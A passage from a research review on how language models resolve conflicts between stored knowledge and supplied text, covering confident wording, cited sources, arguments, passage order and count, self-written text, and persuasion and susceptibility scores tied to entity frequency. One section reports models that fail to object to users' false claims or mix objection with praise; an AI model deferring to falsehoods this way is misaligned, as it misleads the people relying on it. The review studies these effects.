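A significant result here means that a wording ranked consistently high or low across the models. Because the test uses ranks, it does not measure the difference in percentage points. It also compares each wording with chance instead of with the plain statement, so it cannot show directly whether adding "definitely" increases acceptance. It does support the conclusion that hedging reduces acceptance. *Position Matters More Than Channel* found the same on one model. Kevin Du, a lead author of the 19-wording study, had already examined assertive wording with other colleagues in 2024.

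None of the low-ranked wordings commits the speaker to the claim. A brother may be wrong, and a counterfactual does not specify which city is the capital. The models seem to be reading these wordings sensibly, but other results fit that explanation less well. "Suppose London is the capital of France" makes no claim either, yet it ranked high. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because a model that answers "yes" may simply be staying within the supposition, as the user presumably wants. Sarcastic statements imply that the claim is false, but they did not rank significantly low.

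The models also differed widely in how readily they accepted statements, whatever the wording. Larger models accepted less in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and the smallest Gemma chat model accepted nearly everything. Among the Qwen3 chat models, acceptance stayed high at every size, except when the wording varied the source. Chat training usually reduced acceptance. In the 3B and 8B Llama 3 models and the 12B Gemma 3 model, the reduction was largest for statements marked as certain or uncertain. However, the chat version of Qwen3-8B agreed 18.1% more often than the base version.

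### One claim at four strengths

The Noah example can be written at four strengths, with the argued version adapted from Farm:

| Strength | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | The whale in the Bible swallowed Noah. |
| With "definitely" | The whale in the Bible definitely swallowed Noah. |
| With a named source | According to the Oxford Reference, the whale in the Bible swallowed Noah. |
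| Argued | The only whale species that could swallow a man had died out by Jonah's time, so the story cannot be about Jonah. The whale in the Bible swallowed Noah. |

None of these studies tested plain statements, confident wording, named sources and arguments on the same models and questions. The 19 wordings include the plain statement, "definitely" and the named source, but no arguments. Farm compares repeated plain statements with arguments, but has no version that adds only a citation. Its credibility appeals come closest, and GPT-4 abandoned almost as many answers in response to them as to the logical appeals. But the credibility appeals often contain reasons too. In the one about Noah, the speaker claims to have studied Aramaic, Hebrew and Greek for a lifetime, then blames the usual reading on "a linguistic anomaly". We therefore do not know how much a reason adds to a claim that already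 has a respectable source.

There is stronger evidence that a longer text is more effective than a plain statement, since Fouilhé and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both found this. But the longer texts in their comparisons add detail, which is not necessarily argument. A passage can describe Néma's royal palace at length without giving any reason to think Néma is the capital. To separate the effects of argument and detail, an experimenter would need to compare an argued passage with a descriptive one that is equally long and states the claim equally often.

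Reasons and confident wording may also strengthen each other. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, assertive wording did more damage when the note also gave a false reason. If that holds for other models, tests that add "definitely" to a bare statement will underestimate the word's effect in an argued passage.

### Arguments on disputed questions

Farm's arguments were machine-written falsehoods. For *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov used published arguments written by people, taken from Britannica's ProCon website, on 107 disputed issues such as gun control, school uniforms and whether golf is a sport. They asked nine models neutrally worded questions. The prompt contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, a 3:1 majority for one side, or equal numbers for each. They shuffled the arguments so that their order would not affect the result.

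All the models shifted on many issues. Grok 3 had the highest score for openness to argument, 39.2% above the median. But many starting positions were strong. Without arguments, models chose the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of 575 model-issue pairs. Every model tested on the full set also had issues on which one-sided arguments did not move it, and four models had issues on which such arguments moved them in the opposite direction. When Llama 3.1 8B read only arguments against a TikTok ban, its support for the ban rose by 12.2%.

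These results show that fluent human arguments can change what a model writes, even on questions it had answered consistently before. This is relevant to facts because a consistent stance on school uniforms may resist arguments in somewhat the same way as a firmly stored fact such as a capital city. But researchers cannot look up a stance's popularity, and there is no one stored answer for the text to contradict. They also cannot classify a change of stance as a correction or an error. It may be a reasonable response to a good argument on a disputed issue, whereas accepting that London is the capital of France is an error.

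*MillStone* does not test bare assertions. Its baseline is an empty context, so the shifts in models' positions could come from the reasons given, the standing of the people quoted, or the mere presence of text favouring one side. Some of the change also reflects a model becoming willing to answer. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time, and adding arguments of any kind, including balanced ones, sharply reduced its refusals on such topics.

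### Claims by users and claims in documents

GPT-4's resistance in 2023 and the near-total acceptance in 2026 may differ partly because the researchers presented the claim differently. In Farm, a user disagreed with the model in conversation and the model could reply. In the 2026 tests, the claim served as context for a question. Xu and colleagues tried something similar on ChatGPT by writing "Learn the following", listing the false statement five or ten times and then immediately asking the question. ChatGPT gave the wrong answer much more often than it did in conversation, even when the conversation repeated the statement over ten turns. The statements were the same, so the presentation must have made the difference. But the presentation changed in two ways at once, because ChatGPT was told to learn the text and also had no chance to object.

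Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a claim's source more carefully in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They used matched templates to attribute the same kind of claim to either the user or a document, and tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice commonsense and arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained a user claim, a document claim, or both in either order.

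A correct claim multiplied GPT-4o's odds of answering a commonsense question correctly by an estimated 7.9 when it came from a user and 10.5 when it came from a document, a user-to-document ratio of 0.75. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, with a mean of 0.895, so documents usually had more influence, but not by much. Individual models ranged from 0.43 to 1.55. In the Llama family, the average ratio fell from 1.19 before chat training to 0.85 after it, which suggests that the preference for documents comes at least partly from that training.

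Those ratios measure how much correct claims help models. For contrary text, the more relevant figure is how often a model kept a correct answer when the source asserted a wrong one. In one comparison, models did so 41% of the time when the source was a user and 31% when it was a document. They also accepted correct claims slightly less often from users (87%) than from documents (90%). Farm could not reveal this drawback of resisting users because all its claims were false. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models with valid corrections as well as misleading ones.

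*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. In the prompts, a student or professor stated a falsehood and asked for search terms or papers about it. Models objected less when the user attributed the falsehood to a textbook than to a friend. This is consistent with the high rank of named authorities among the 19 wordings, and it comes from newer models and a more natural request.

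Across all these requests, 65.3% of replies contained some objection, and 29.4% mixed objection with praise or confirmation. The remaining third or so contained no objection, though this doesn't necessarily mean they accepted the claim. Most of the models objected more often when the user just asked whether the statement was true, so some of the replies without an objection came from models that could have identified the error.

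No study has yet compared claims from users with claims from documents on well-known and obscure entities. Li and colleagues did not use questions about such entities, and *Pushback in a Haystack* has no condition with a supplied document. The 19-wording study describes its statements as user beliefs, but its example prompts put the statement directly before the question with no label, so a model could just as easily treat it as context.

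The form of the claim may also change how much its source matters. Li and colleagues compared short claims that only named an answer with claims that GPT-4o had tailored to the question. On the commonsense questions, being right without context multiplied the odds of a correct final answer by 25.7 with short claims and by 13.7 with tailored ones, so tailoring nearly halved the influence of the model's own answer. It also raised the user-to-document ratio from 0.85 to 0.97, which means it hardly mattered whether the user or a document had made a tailored claim.

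## Supporting and contradicting passages shown together

Xie and colleagues also put a supporting and a contrary passage into the same prompt. They reused the tested model's own background paragraph and ChatGPT's contrary passage, placed them in random order and kept the same three answer options.

With two contrary passages and no supporting one, GPT-4 had kept its memory answer in only 8.9% of the cases counted on PopQA. With one passage on each side, it did so in 65.4%. The other models moved in the same direction:

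| Model | PopQA, memorization ratio | PopQA, "Uncertain" | StrategyQA, memorization ratio | StrategyQA, "Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43.0% | 0.6% | 50.0% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4 | 65.4% | 5.3% | 72.8% | 20.0% |
| PaLM2 | 56.8% | 4.4% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 52.3% | 0.3% | 56.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 58.4% | 0.1% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama2-70B | 58.4% | 0.3% | 57.8% | 2.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 45.9% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 0.2% |
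| Vicuna-33B | 51.7% | 0.1% | 53.1% | 2.1% |

Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias. The label suits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, whose ratio of 43.0% on PopQA means it chose the contrary answer more often than its own. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's ratio of 50.0% excludes the roughly one third of its replies that were "Uncertain", a sensible reply when two passages contradict each other. Counting all replies, it gave each of the two answers about 33% of the time.

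The mixed prompts also left out the phrase "and your knowledge", which the one-sided prompts had included when telling the model to answer according to the given information. This should have made the model rely less on its memory, so that change can't explain why the ratios rose.

### Popularity and the order of the passages

The ratio was higher for questions about more popular subjects. Xie and colleagues plotted it against popularity for ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM2 and Llama2-7B, and GPT-4 reached about 80% on the most popular questions. They suggest that models form firmer beliefs about popular entities because those entities appear more often in the training text.

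This is fairly direct evidence for the popularity hypothesis, but memory answers are also more often right for well-known subjects. The contrary passages were therefore probably false more often for popular questions than for obscure ones, and a model that simply recognised implausible passages would produce a similar slope. Comparing popular and obscure questions only where the memory answer was right would remove much of this problem.

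Order had a larger effect than popularity on some models:

| Model | PopQA, supporting passage first | PopQA, contrary passage first | StrategyQA, supporting passage first | StrategyQA, contrary passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% | 59.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% | 73.6% | 70.5% |
| PaLM2 | 38.6% | 72.2% | 43.6% | 76.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 33.3% | 82.8% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

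On PopQA, Llama2-7B kept its memory answer in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came last. The model tended to follow whichever passage was nearer the question, so its average of 58.4% mostly reflects passage order rather than a mild preference for memory. On StrategyQA, the same model showed almost no order effect. ChatGPT leaned towards the first passage on both datasets, and order barely affected GPT-4. Small differences in these results mean little, since GPT-4's random-order ratio on PopQA was 61.9% in the order experiment and 65.4% in the experiment on proportions.

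Newer models are also sensitive to order, though not always in the same direction. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on conflicting written and numerical evidence. It found that order affected nearly all of them, and that coming last helped the text much more than the numbers. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested models with web passages on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The models kept their initial answer more often when the supporting passage came first, though for Llama-3.1-70B the advantage was only 3.5%.

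### Changing the balance of evidence

Xie and colleagues then varied the number of passages on each side. These are the memorization ratios of two models on PopQA:

| Supporting passages | Contrary passages | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 50.3% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 91.0% | 86.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

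Both models generally gave the answer that more passages supported. But when shown two contrary passages and one supporting passage, GPT-4 still kept its memory answer half the time, and Vicuna-33B did so 49.5% of the time. The other six models kept theirs between 15.8% and 34.6% of the time.

The added passages differed in kind as well as number. The researchers used human-written text, mostly from Wikipedia, that supported the correct answer, and had ChatGPT write more passages to balance the two sides. The human-written text therefore supported the model's memory answer if that answer was correct, and the contrary answer otherwise.

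The number of passages is also a poor measure of how much independent evidence they contain. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting tables and attributed them to different sources. The models normally preferred a government source to social media, but showing the social-media table twice reversed the preference, even when both copies named the same source. Naphade challenged models' initial answers with either distinct passages or reworded copies of a single passage. The copies changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer in 69.8% of cases, compared with 62.9% for the distinct passages, and three other models showed the same pattern. When the prompt already contained one passage for each side, the models needed more evidence to change their answers, and copies lost some of their advantage. Models that appear to defer to a majority may therefore be responding partly to repetition.

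Cutting the contrary passage down to its answer had made ChatGPT much less likely to choose that answer, but cutting the supporting passage in the same way did not lower its rate of memory answers (43.9%, against 42.7% with the full passage). Xie and colleagues take this as further evidence of confirmation bias. The supporting passage may also have contained little that ChatGPT had not already stored, so that mentioning the answer was enough. *Task Matters* reports a similar finding by Kortukov and colleagues (2024), that a model was more likely to keep a wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the text.

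Splitting a passage into separate facts made it less persuasive to ChatGPT. StrategyQA supplies several facts for each question, which the researchers normally merged into one passage. When they instead listed the facts behind ChatGPT's preferred answer separately, ChatGPT switched to the answer supported by the intact opposing passage in 38.2% of cases. This suggests that coherence matters, because the split changed how the facts fitted together but not the facts themselves, though some of the switches may have come from ordinary variation between runs.

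Irrelevant passages had little effect on ChatGPT's choice between the two sides. With one irrelevant passage added to the pair, it gave the memory answer 46.7% of the time and the contrary answer 49.7%. With three, the figures were 45.6% and 48.8%. The effect was much greater when the prompt contained only irrelevant passages. Given one, ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" 72.0% of the time and its memory answer 9.8%. Llama2-7B picked an answer from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time. Nothing in these prompts contradicted the stored answers, yet the models rarely gave them. High ratios in the mixed tests are therefore poor evidence that models generally keep their stored answers when shown other text. The models seem to have needed some text supporting the memory answer to choose it.

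### ConflictBank

In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on 12 models from the Gemma, Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen1.5 families. They built 553,117 questions from Wikidata and had Llama-3-70B write both the supporting and the contradicting passages. They tested each model only on questions it could answer correctly both with and without a supporting passage. The answers the models gave from memory were therefore all correct, unlike those in the experiments by Xie and colleagues.

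The dataset has three kinds of contrary passage. One question asks which award Anne Hathaway received, and the stored answer is a Primetime Emmy. The misinformation passage says the actress won a Hugo Award for a science-fiction novel. The temporal passage dates that award to April 2033, and the semantic passage attributes it to a different Anne Hathaway, a writer.

When shown only a contrary passage, every model had a memorization ratio below 50%, and the ratio was lowest for the semantic passages. Su and colleagues report that every ratio exceeded 50% when the models saw one passage on each side, which they consider a confirmation of the earlier finding. However, they also give two-passage ratios of 9.45%, 7.77% and 3.73% for Llama2-70B, which are inconsistent with that claim and would make more sense as one-passage results.

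A model that accepts a temporal or semantic passage isn't clearly wrong, because the question doesn't specify a year or which Anne Hathaway is meant. When the researchers added these details to the questions, Llama3-70B's two-passage ratio fell from 67.52% to 8.31%. They conclude that specific, detailed text makes a model more likely to rely on external knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the new question is about the situation in the contrary passage. If the question is about Anne Hathaway the writer, the model should answer "Hugo Award".

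Larger models in the same family had lower ratios when they saw both passages. In the Llama2 family, the average ratio fell by 5.12% from 7B to 13B and by 6.37% from 13B to 70B. But Xie and colleagues found the same ratio on PopQA for Llama2-7B and Llama2-70B, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models kept their memory answers more often when shown a single contrary sentence. Across ten Llama and Qwen models, Naphade found that documents shifted the answer probabilities of larger models somewhat less, although size explained less than half of the variation.

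Selection may explain part of the disagreement. A larger model correctly answers a greater number of obscure questions, so its ConflictBank test set may include weakly stored facts that are missing from a smaller model's set. Testing all sizes on only the questions that every model answered correctly would show whether the decline remains.

Larger models also tended to favour the later passage. With the contrary passage last, the ratio was 56.44% for Llama2-7B and 38.97% for Llama2-70B. Xie and colleagues found 33.3% for Llama2-7B with the same order on PopQA. The two groups used different questions and recorded answers differently, so order effects in one set-up may not carry over to another.

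### Whether keeping the memory answer is a bias

*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) summarises confirmation bias in psychology as favouring information that supports an existing belief and underweighting information that conflicts with it. A high memorization ratio does not establish this bias, because a reasoner that gives two opposed passages equal weight should also keep its initial belief, which may have been strong.

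Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let O be the odds of the memory answer against the contrary answer. Each passage has a likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable the passage would be if the memory answer were true than if the contrary answer were. If the passages are independent,

$$O_{\text{after}} = O_{\text{before}} \times L_{\text{supporting}} \times L_{\text{contrary}}$$

Suppose the odds that the memory answer is correct start at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The supporting passage has a likelihood ratio of 100 and the contrary passage one of 1/100. They cancel out and the probability stays at 90%, so keeping the memory answer is not in itself an error. The contrary passage alone would reduce the odds to 9 to 100, a probability of about 8%.

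One rule can therefore produce both main results, that models readily accept a lone contrary passage and that they favor memory when both sides appear. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists this pair among the field's seemingly contradictory findings, and Jeripity Venkata assigns single-passage and mixed-passage results to separate regimes. Explaining the broad pattern requires neither a contradiction nor a change of regime. The rule also fits the popularity result, since a better-known fact should start with higher odds.

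The instruction complicates this defence because the mixed prompts called for an answer based on the given information and didn't mention the model's own knowledge. A model that followed this literally would ignore its starting odds and have no reason to prefer either of two equally strong passages. Keeping the memory answer could then be a failure to follow the instruction, even if it was a reasonable judgement about the facts.

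A model that was actually biased would give unequal weight to supporting and contrary passages. These weights are easier to compare in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), because each independent passage then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. With one passage on each side, GPT-4's ratio was 65.4%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.64. A second supporting passage raised the log-odds by about 1.7, to 2.31, while a second contrary passage lowered them by about 0.6, to 0.01. ChatGPT's changes were similar, at about 2.1 and 0.6, even though its ratio with one passage on each side was below 50%.

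These numbers are an illustration based on pooled rates, not a fitted model. Treating them as fixed weights would be absurd, because removing one passage from each side would then leave GPT-4 at about −0.4, meaning it preferred the contrary answer before reading anything.

Pooling different questions can also create the imbalance. Suppose GPT-4 always keeps its memory answer on half the questions as long as one supporting passage is present. On the other half, it keeps the answer 30% of the time with one passage on each side, so the overall rate is 65%. If each further supporting passage raises the log-odds on that second half by 2.4, and each further contrary passage lowers them by the same amount, the overall rate becomes 91% after a second supporting passage and 52% after a second contrary one. GPT-4's actual rates were 91.0% and 50.3%, so equal weights for supporting and contrary passages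 could produce almost the same pattern.

Adding a passage to both sides at once avoids this problem. If the new passages are equally strong, the ratio should stay the same on every question, and therefore across the pooled questions. On PopQA, the ratio rose for seven of the eight models, all except PaLM2, and GPT-4's rose from 65.4% to 75.4%. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 and ChatGPT barely changed, while PaLM2, Qwen-7B and Llama2-70B rose by 10 to 13 points. These results are better evidence of unequal weights, at least on PopQA, but the new passages came from different kinds of source, so they may not have been equally strong.

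Recent work suggests that newer models do not generally give too much weight to their prior beliefs. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated that models gave less than full weight to their prior support for an answer in every case measured. Even so, in all nine models tested on arithmetic, a wrong value was more persuasive if the model had already leaned towards it.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models a biological hypothesis and then real experimental results, one at a time. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave a probability after each result, and the researchers measured each change in log-odds. The models changed their probabilities more than the results justified, and the order of the results mattered. A model that clung to its prior would instead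 change its probability too little. However, these hypotheses concern specific experiments, and a model may treat a firmly stored fact differently.

### Text that the model wrote itself

Models may also favour text they wrote themselves, whatever it supports. Xie and colleagues tested eight models, seven of which read a supporting passage they had written and a contrary passage written by ChatGPT. Only ChatGPT had written both of the passages it read, and its ratio when shown one passage on each side was the lowest of the eight on both question sets. A preference for self-written text would produce this result, but so could many other differences between ChatGPT and the other models. The prompt did not identify the supporting passage as the model's own, so any such preference would be a response to the text itself rather than commitment to an earlier answer.

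In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models favour generated text over retrieved text. They paired a Wikipedia passage from a search program with a passage of nearly equal length written by a language model, and kept only pairs in which exactly one passage, shown alone, led the model to the correct answer. When shown both passages, GPT-4 answered 91.3% of the Natural Questions items correctly if the generated passage was the one that had led to the correct answer, but only 17.7% if it was the Wikipedia passage. GPT-3.5 and two Llama2 models also favoured generated text. The preference extended to text from other models but was usually strongest for a model's own.

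A model's own passage will often match its memory, so Tan, Sun and colleagues repeated the test on questions where the model's answer from memory, the answer in the Wikipedia passage and the answer in the generated passage were all different. GPT-3.5 still gave the answer from its own passage 67.8% of the time, compared with 12.9% for Wikipedia and 0.9% for memory, so agreement with memory can't explain the preference. But the model had answered these questions one way when asked directly and another way when writing the passage, which suggests that its memory was unsteady. The results are therefore little guide to what happens when a passage contradicts a firm memory.

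Generated passages shared more words with the question than the Wikipedia passages did, and the preference was generally stronger where this difference was larger. Completeness also mattered. The search program used fixed-length pieces of articles, which often began or ended in the middle of a thought, whereas the generated passages were whole. To imitate these incomplete pieces, the researchers had models write longer passages and then cut them to the length of the Wikipedia ones.

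Scores range from −1 (the model always gives the Wikipedia answer) to 1 (it always gives the generated answer). Cutting the generated passages short lowered GPT-3.5's score on Natural Questions from 0.75 to 0.48 and Llama2-13B's from 0.61 to 0.22, but both models still chose the generated answer more often than the Wikipedia answer. Cutting only at the end of a sentence gave similar scores, 0.49 and 0.26, so the lost content mattered more than the broken sentences. Together with ChatGPT's response to split-up facts, this suggests that a complete account has an advantage over fragments when a prompt contains both.

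Models probably do not favour memory in mixed prompts only because they wrote the supporting text themselves. When Xie and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's supporting paragraph with the bare answer, ChatGPT gave its remembered answer no less often. In ConflictBank, Llama-3-70B wrote both the supporting and contradicting passages, yet models from the other families reportedly favoured the supporting ones too. Those passages were also true, though, so they probably fitted better with the rest of what the models had learned.

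### The missing control

To find out how much memory contributes, researchers would need to show the model balanced passages about facts it does not know. They could invent an entity, write two passages giving it different answers, and label one of them "supporting" at random. The ratio should then be about 50%. Using the same types of passages, from the same writers, as in the main experiment would show whether one type is more persuasive when memory plays no role. Researchers could also measure each passage's strength by showing it alone. They could combine that strength with the model's initial confidence in a known fact, then check whether the model kept its memory answer more often than Bayes' rule predicts.

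Neither of the main mixed-passage experiments includes, as a control, questions the model has no answer to. Xie and colleagues dropped questions to which a model replied "Unknown", and Su and colleagues kept only those it answered correctly. The least popular PopQA questions are a partial substitute, because a model usually has some answer to them, often a wrong one.

In one experiment, Su and colleagues weakened Qwen1.5-4B's memory by continuing to train it on text that included contradictions of known facts. They then gave it one passage for each side, with the contrary one last. Its rate of contrary answers rose from 77.52% to 82.08%. A weaker memory should have this effect, but the change is small, and the model already followed the last passage most of the time before this training.

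*MemoReason* (2026) gave models the same document-based tasks about real and fictitious entities. Models succeeded only on the real version more often than only on the fictitious one, which is consistent with familiarity helping them reason about a document. A supporting passage about a well-known subject might therefore be easier for a model to use, even if the model gave no extra weight to its stored answer, so the control with invented entities should also include real, familiar entities, each paired with a fact about it that the model has never learned.

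## Entity frequency and measured shifts in answer probabilities

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) used a version of that control in research on single sentences. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, they asked models about real entities, such as the singer Adele, and invented ones, such as a person named Udo König, and measured how much short contexts shifted the answers. They also counted how often the real entities occurred in the models' training text, a frequency that page views only approximate.

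The measurements use answer probabilities instead of final answers. If a contrary sentence lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 95% to 55%, the model still answers Warsaw, so the change appears in a score based on probabilities but not in the memorization ratio.

### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Let q be a question about one entity, c a context placed before it and A the model's answer. The *persuasion score* of the context is

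$$\psi(c,q)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A\mid c,q)\,\|\,p(A\mid q)\big)=\sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\ln\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

Here p(A | c, q) denotes the answer probabilities after the model has read c. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far these probabilities are from the baseline p(A | q) and is zero if the two are identical. Its unit is the nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

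The *susceptibility score* belongs to the question and its entity. It is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how likely each context is:

$$\chi(q)=\sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q)=I(C;A\mid q)$$

I(C; A | q) is the mutual information between context and answer, or how much we learn about the answer from knowing which context the model read. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the answer, so it is at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats, when only two answers are possible.

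The baseline is easy to misread. p(A | q) looks like the model's answer probabilities without any context, and Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, describe the score as a comparison of the answers before and after the context. But the definition makes it an average over the contexts:

$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_c p(c)\,p(a\mid c,q)$$

To see the difference, suppose the model reads one of two equally likely contexts and can give only the answer from its memory or one other answer.

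| | Familiar entity | Unfamiliar entity |
|---|---|---|
| Memory answer after context 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Memory answer after context 2 | 80% | 10% |
| Average of the two (the baseline) | 87.5% | 50% |
| Persuasion score of context 1 | 0.032 | 0.368 |
| Persuasion score of context 2 | 0.022 | 0.368 |
| Susceptibility score | 0.027 | 0.368 |

For the familiar entity, the score of context 1 is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.875) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.125) = 0.032 nats. The same formula gives the other scores. The unfamiliar entity's susceptibility is more than 13 times the familiar entity's because the model's answer about the unfamiliar entity depends heavily on which context it read.

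If the model gives the memory answer for the unfamiliar entity 90% of the time without any context, then context 1 would score zero against that baseline, because it changed nothing, and context 2 would score 1.76. Both score 0.368 when the baseline is the average.

A low susceptibility score doesn't always indicate a firm memory. Suppose two contexts assert the same false answer, and each lowers the probability of the model's memorized answer from 95% to 5%. The average across contexts is also 5%, so the susceptibility score is zero, even though the model accepted the false answer almost every time. The score measures how much the model's answers differ between contexts, so it is informative only if the contexts point to different answers.

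The persuasion score also doesn't indicate which answer a context makes more likely. For the familiar entity in the table, context 1 leaves the memory answer at 95% but scores higher than context 2, which lowers it to 80%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore proposed a targeted score. Its simplest form is the probability of a chosen answer with the context minus its probability without the context, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

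One test of the score used 500 questions about official languages, preceded by false sentences such as "The official language of Brazil is French". The score was generally higher when Qwen-2.5 7B switched to the false answer, as it should be. But some sentences scored high without changing the final answer, so counting changed answers misses part of the influence. In another test, contradictory information had more effect at the start or end of a context than in the middle, but the final answers did not show this pattern.

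### Real and invented entities

Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as a place's capital or a person's university, from YAGO, a database of facts. For each relation, they sampled 50 real entities and used GPT-4 to invent 50 more. They then generated 600 one-sentence contexts per relation from templates, with each entity appearing in six. A third of the contexts were plain claims, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", a third added "definitely", and a third said that an answer was wrong.

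The researchers wrote two open questions and two yes-no questions for each relation and tested six Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured the probability of the next token instead of the whole answer. Two answers that begin with the same token therefore look identical, which adds noise.

On Pythia-6.9B, the real entities had significantly lower susceptibility scores than the invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-no. The gap generally widened with model size, and the smallest model showed no significant difference on any relation. Du and colleagues suspect that where no difference appeared, the model knew little about the real entities either. They found some support for this with open questions, where the difference tended to be clearer for relations whose real entities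 were more frequent in the training text, but the correlation was small.

They then measured degrees of familiarity by searching the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models, and counting the places where an entity and its answer occurred within 50 words of each other. On Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between this count and the susceptibility score was −0.23. More frequent pairs tended to be less susceptible, as the popularity hypothesis predicts, but frequency accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranks (the square of the correlation).

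An entity's score reflects how easily any text of the same form changes an answer, not only how readily the model accepts a direct contradiction. The experiment averages over 600 sentences for each entity, and 594 of them are about other entities. If those 594 all left the same answer probabilities, the other six could add at most about 0.074 nats to the score, even if each produced a different answer with certainty. Any higher score must come partly from sentences about other entities, as when a sentence about Slovenia changes the answer to a question about Poland.

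Persuasion scores, which treat each sentence separately, were generally higher for sentences that mentioned the entity than for those that did not. Depending on the model, the difference was significant for 95% to 100% of relations with open questions and 83% to 100% with yes-no questions. On open questions, mentioning the entity had a larger effect than either assertive wording or negation in every model.

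On Pythia-6.9B, making the wording more assertive by adding "definitely" significantly raised the scores for most relations when the question was yes-no, but for few when it was open. The effect was largest in the 1.4B and 2.8B models. Du and colleagues think "definitely" may simply make "Yes" a likelier next word. The later test of 19 wordings fits this possibility. In that test, a general lean towards "Yes" could not count as acceptance, and "definitely" ranked no higher than chance.

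On Pythia-6.9B, denials and assertions had significantly different persuasion scores for 88% of relations with yes-no questions and 74% with open ones. Denials such as "The capital is not X" were more persuasive than assertions such as "The capital is X" for some relations and less persuasive for others. The score measures only the size of the shift in answer probabilities, so a persuasive denial may have made X either less or more likely.

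The persuasion score is also only a rough guide to acceptance. Du and colleagues compared sentences that led Pythia-6.9B to give the answer in the context with sentences that left its original answer in place. The first group had significantly higher scores for 59% of relations with open questions, but for only 34% with yes-no questions.

### Why frequency sets a ceiling

The upper limit of the susceptibility scores falls as the training frequency of an entity-answer pair rises. Rare pairs have scores from near zero up to the highest in the data, while frequent pairs have only low ones. Du and colleagues found this pattern at every model size, and also when they replaced training frequency with the number of links an entity has for the relation in YAGO.

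The susceptibility score can be low for a frequent fact because the model gives the same answer regardless of context. The score can be high for a rare fact, but it isn't always. A model with no information about an entity may split its probability evenly between two answers after every context, so its score is zero. It may also default to a guess, such as German for the language of anyone called Udo König, and that guess can be as stable as a memorized fact.

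Plotting an entity's susceptibility score against its memorization ratio gives a similar shape. Susceptibility is low when the ratio is high but can take any value when the ratio is low, partly because the ratio does not distinguish answers the model was confident in from those it had little confidence in. On yes-no questions, the typical score even rose with the ratio. The correct answer to all of those questions was "Yes", so the researchers suspect that some contexts merely made the model more confident in "Yes".

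Other causes of scatter are unrelated to memory. Susceptibility varies by relation, but the frequency analysis averages over all the questions that apply to an entity. The researchers counted pairs in about a third of the Pile by matching exact names, after removing about 200 supposed entities that were really common English words. Errors in such counts weaken any correlation. The ceiling could also partly reflect sample size. If the data contain fewer very frequent pairs than rare ones, the highest score among the frequent pairs will tend to be lower by chance.

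For a single question, low entity frequency only weakly predicts that the model's answer will be easy to shift. High frequency is better evidence that the answer will be hard to shift.

### Frequent countries and famous capitals

An earlier experiment used only direct contradictions. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others and put the false claim before the question, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They ran the resulting 62,992 prompts on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and on the GPT-2 family, and counted how often each country and city occurred in the Pile. They did not have GPT-2's training text, so the counts only approximate how often those models saw each name.

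Models gave the true capital more often for more frequent countries. They also accepted the city in the false sentence less often when that city was frequent than when it was rare. For example, they tended to keep the answer from memory when the sentence named Beijing as the capital, but were more likely to accept Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. As model size increased, models began to favour the true capital first for the most frequent countries and only later for less frequent ones.

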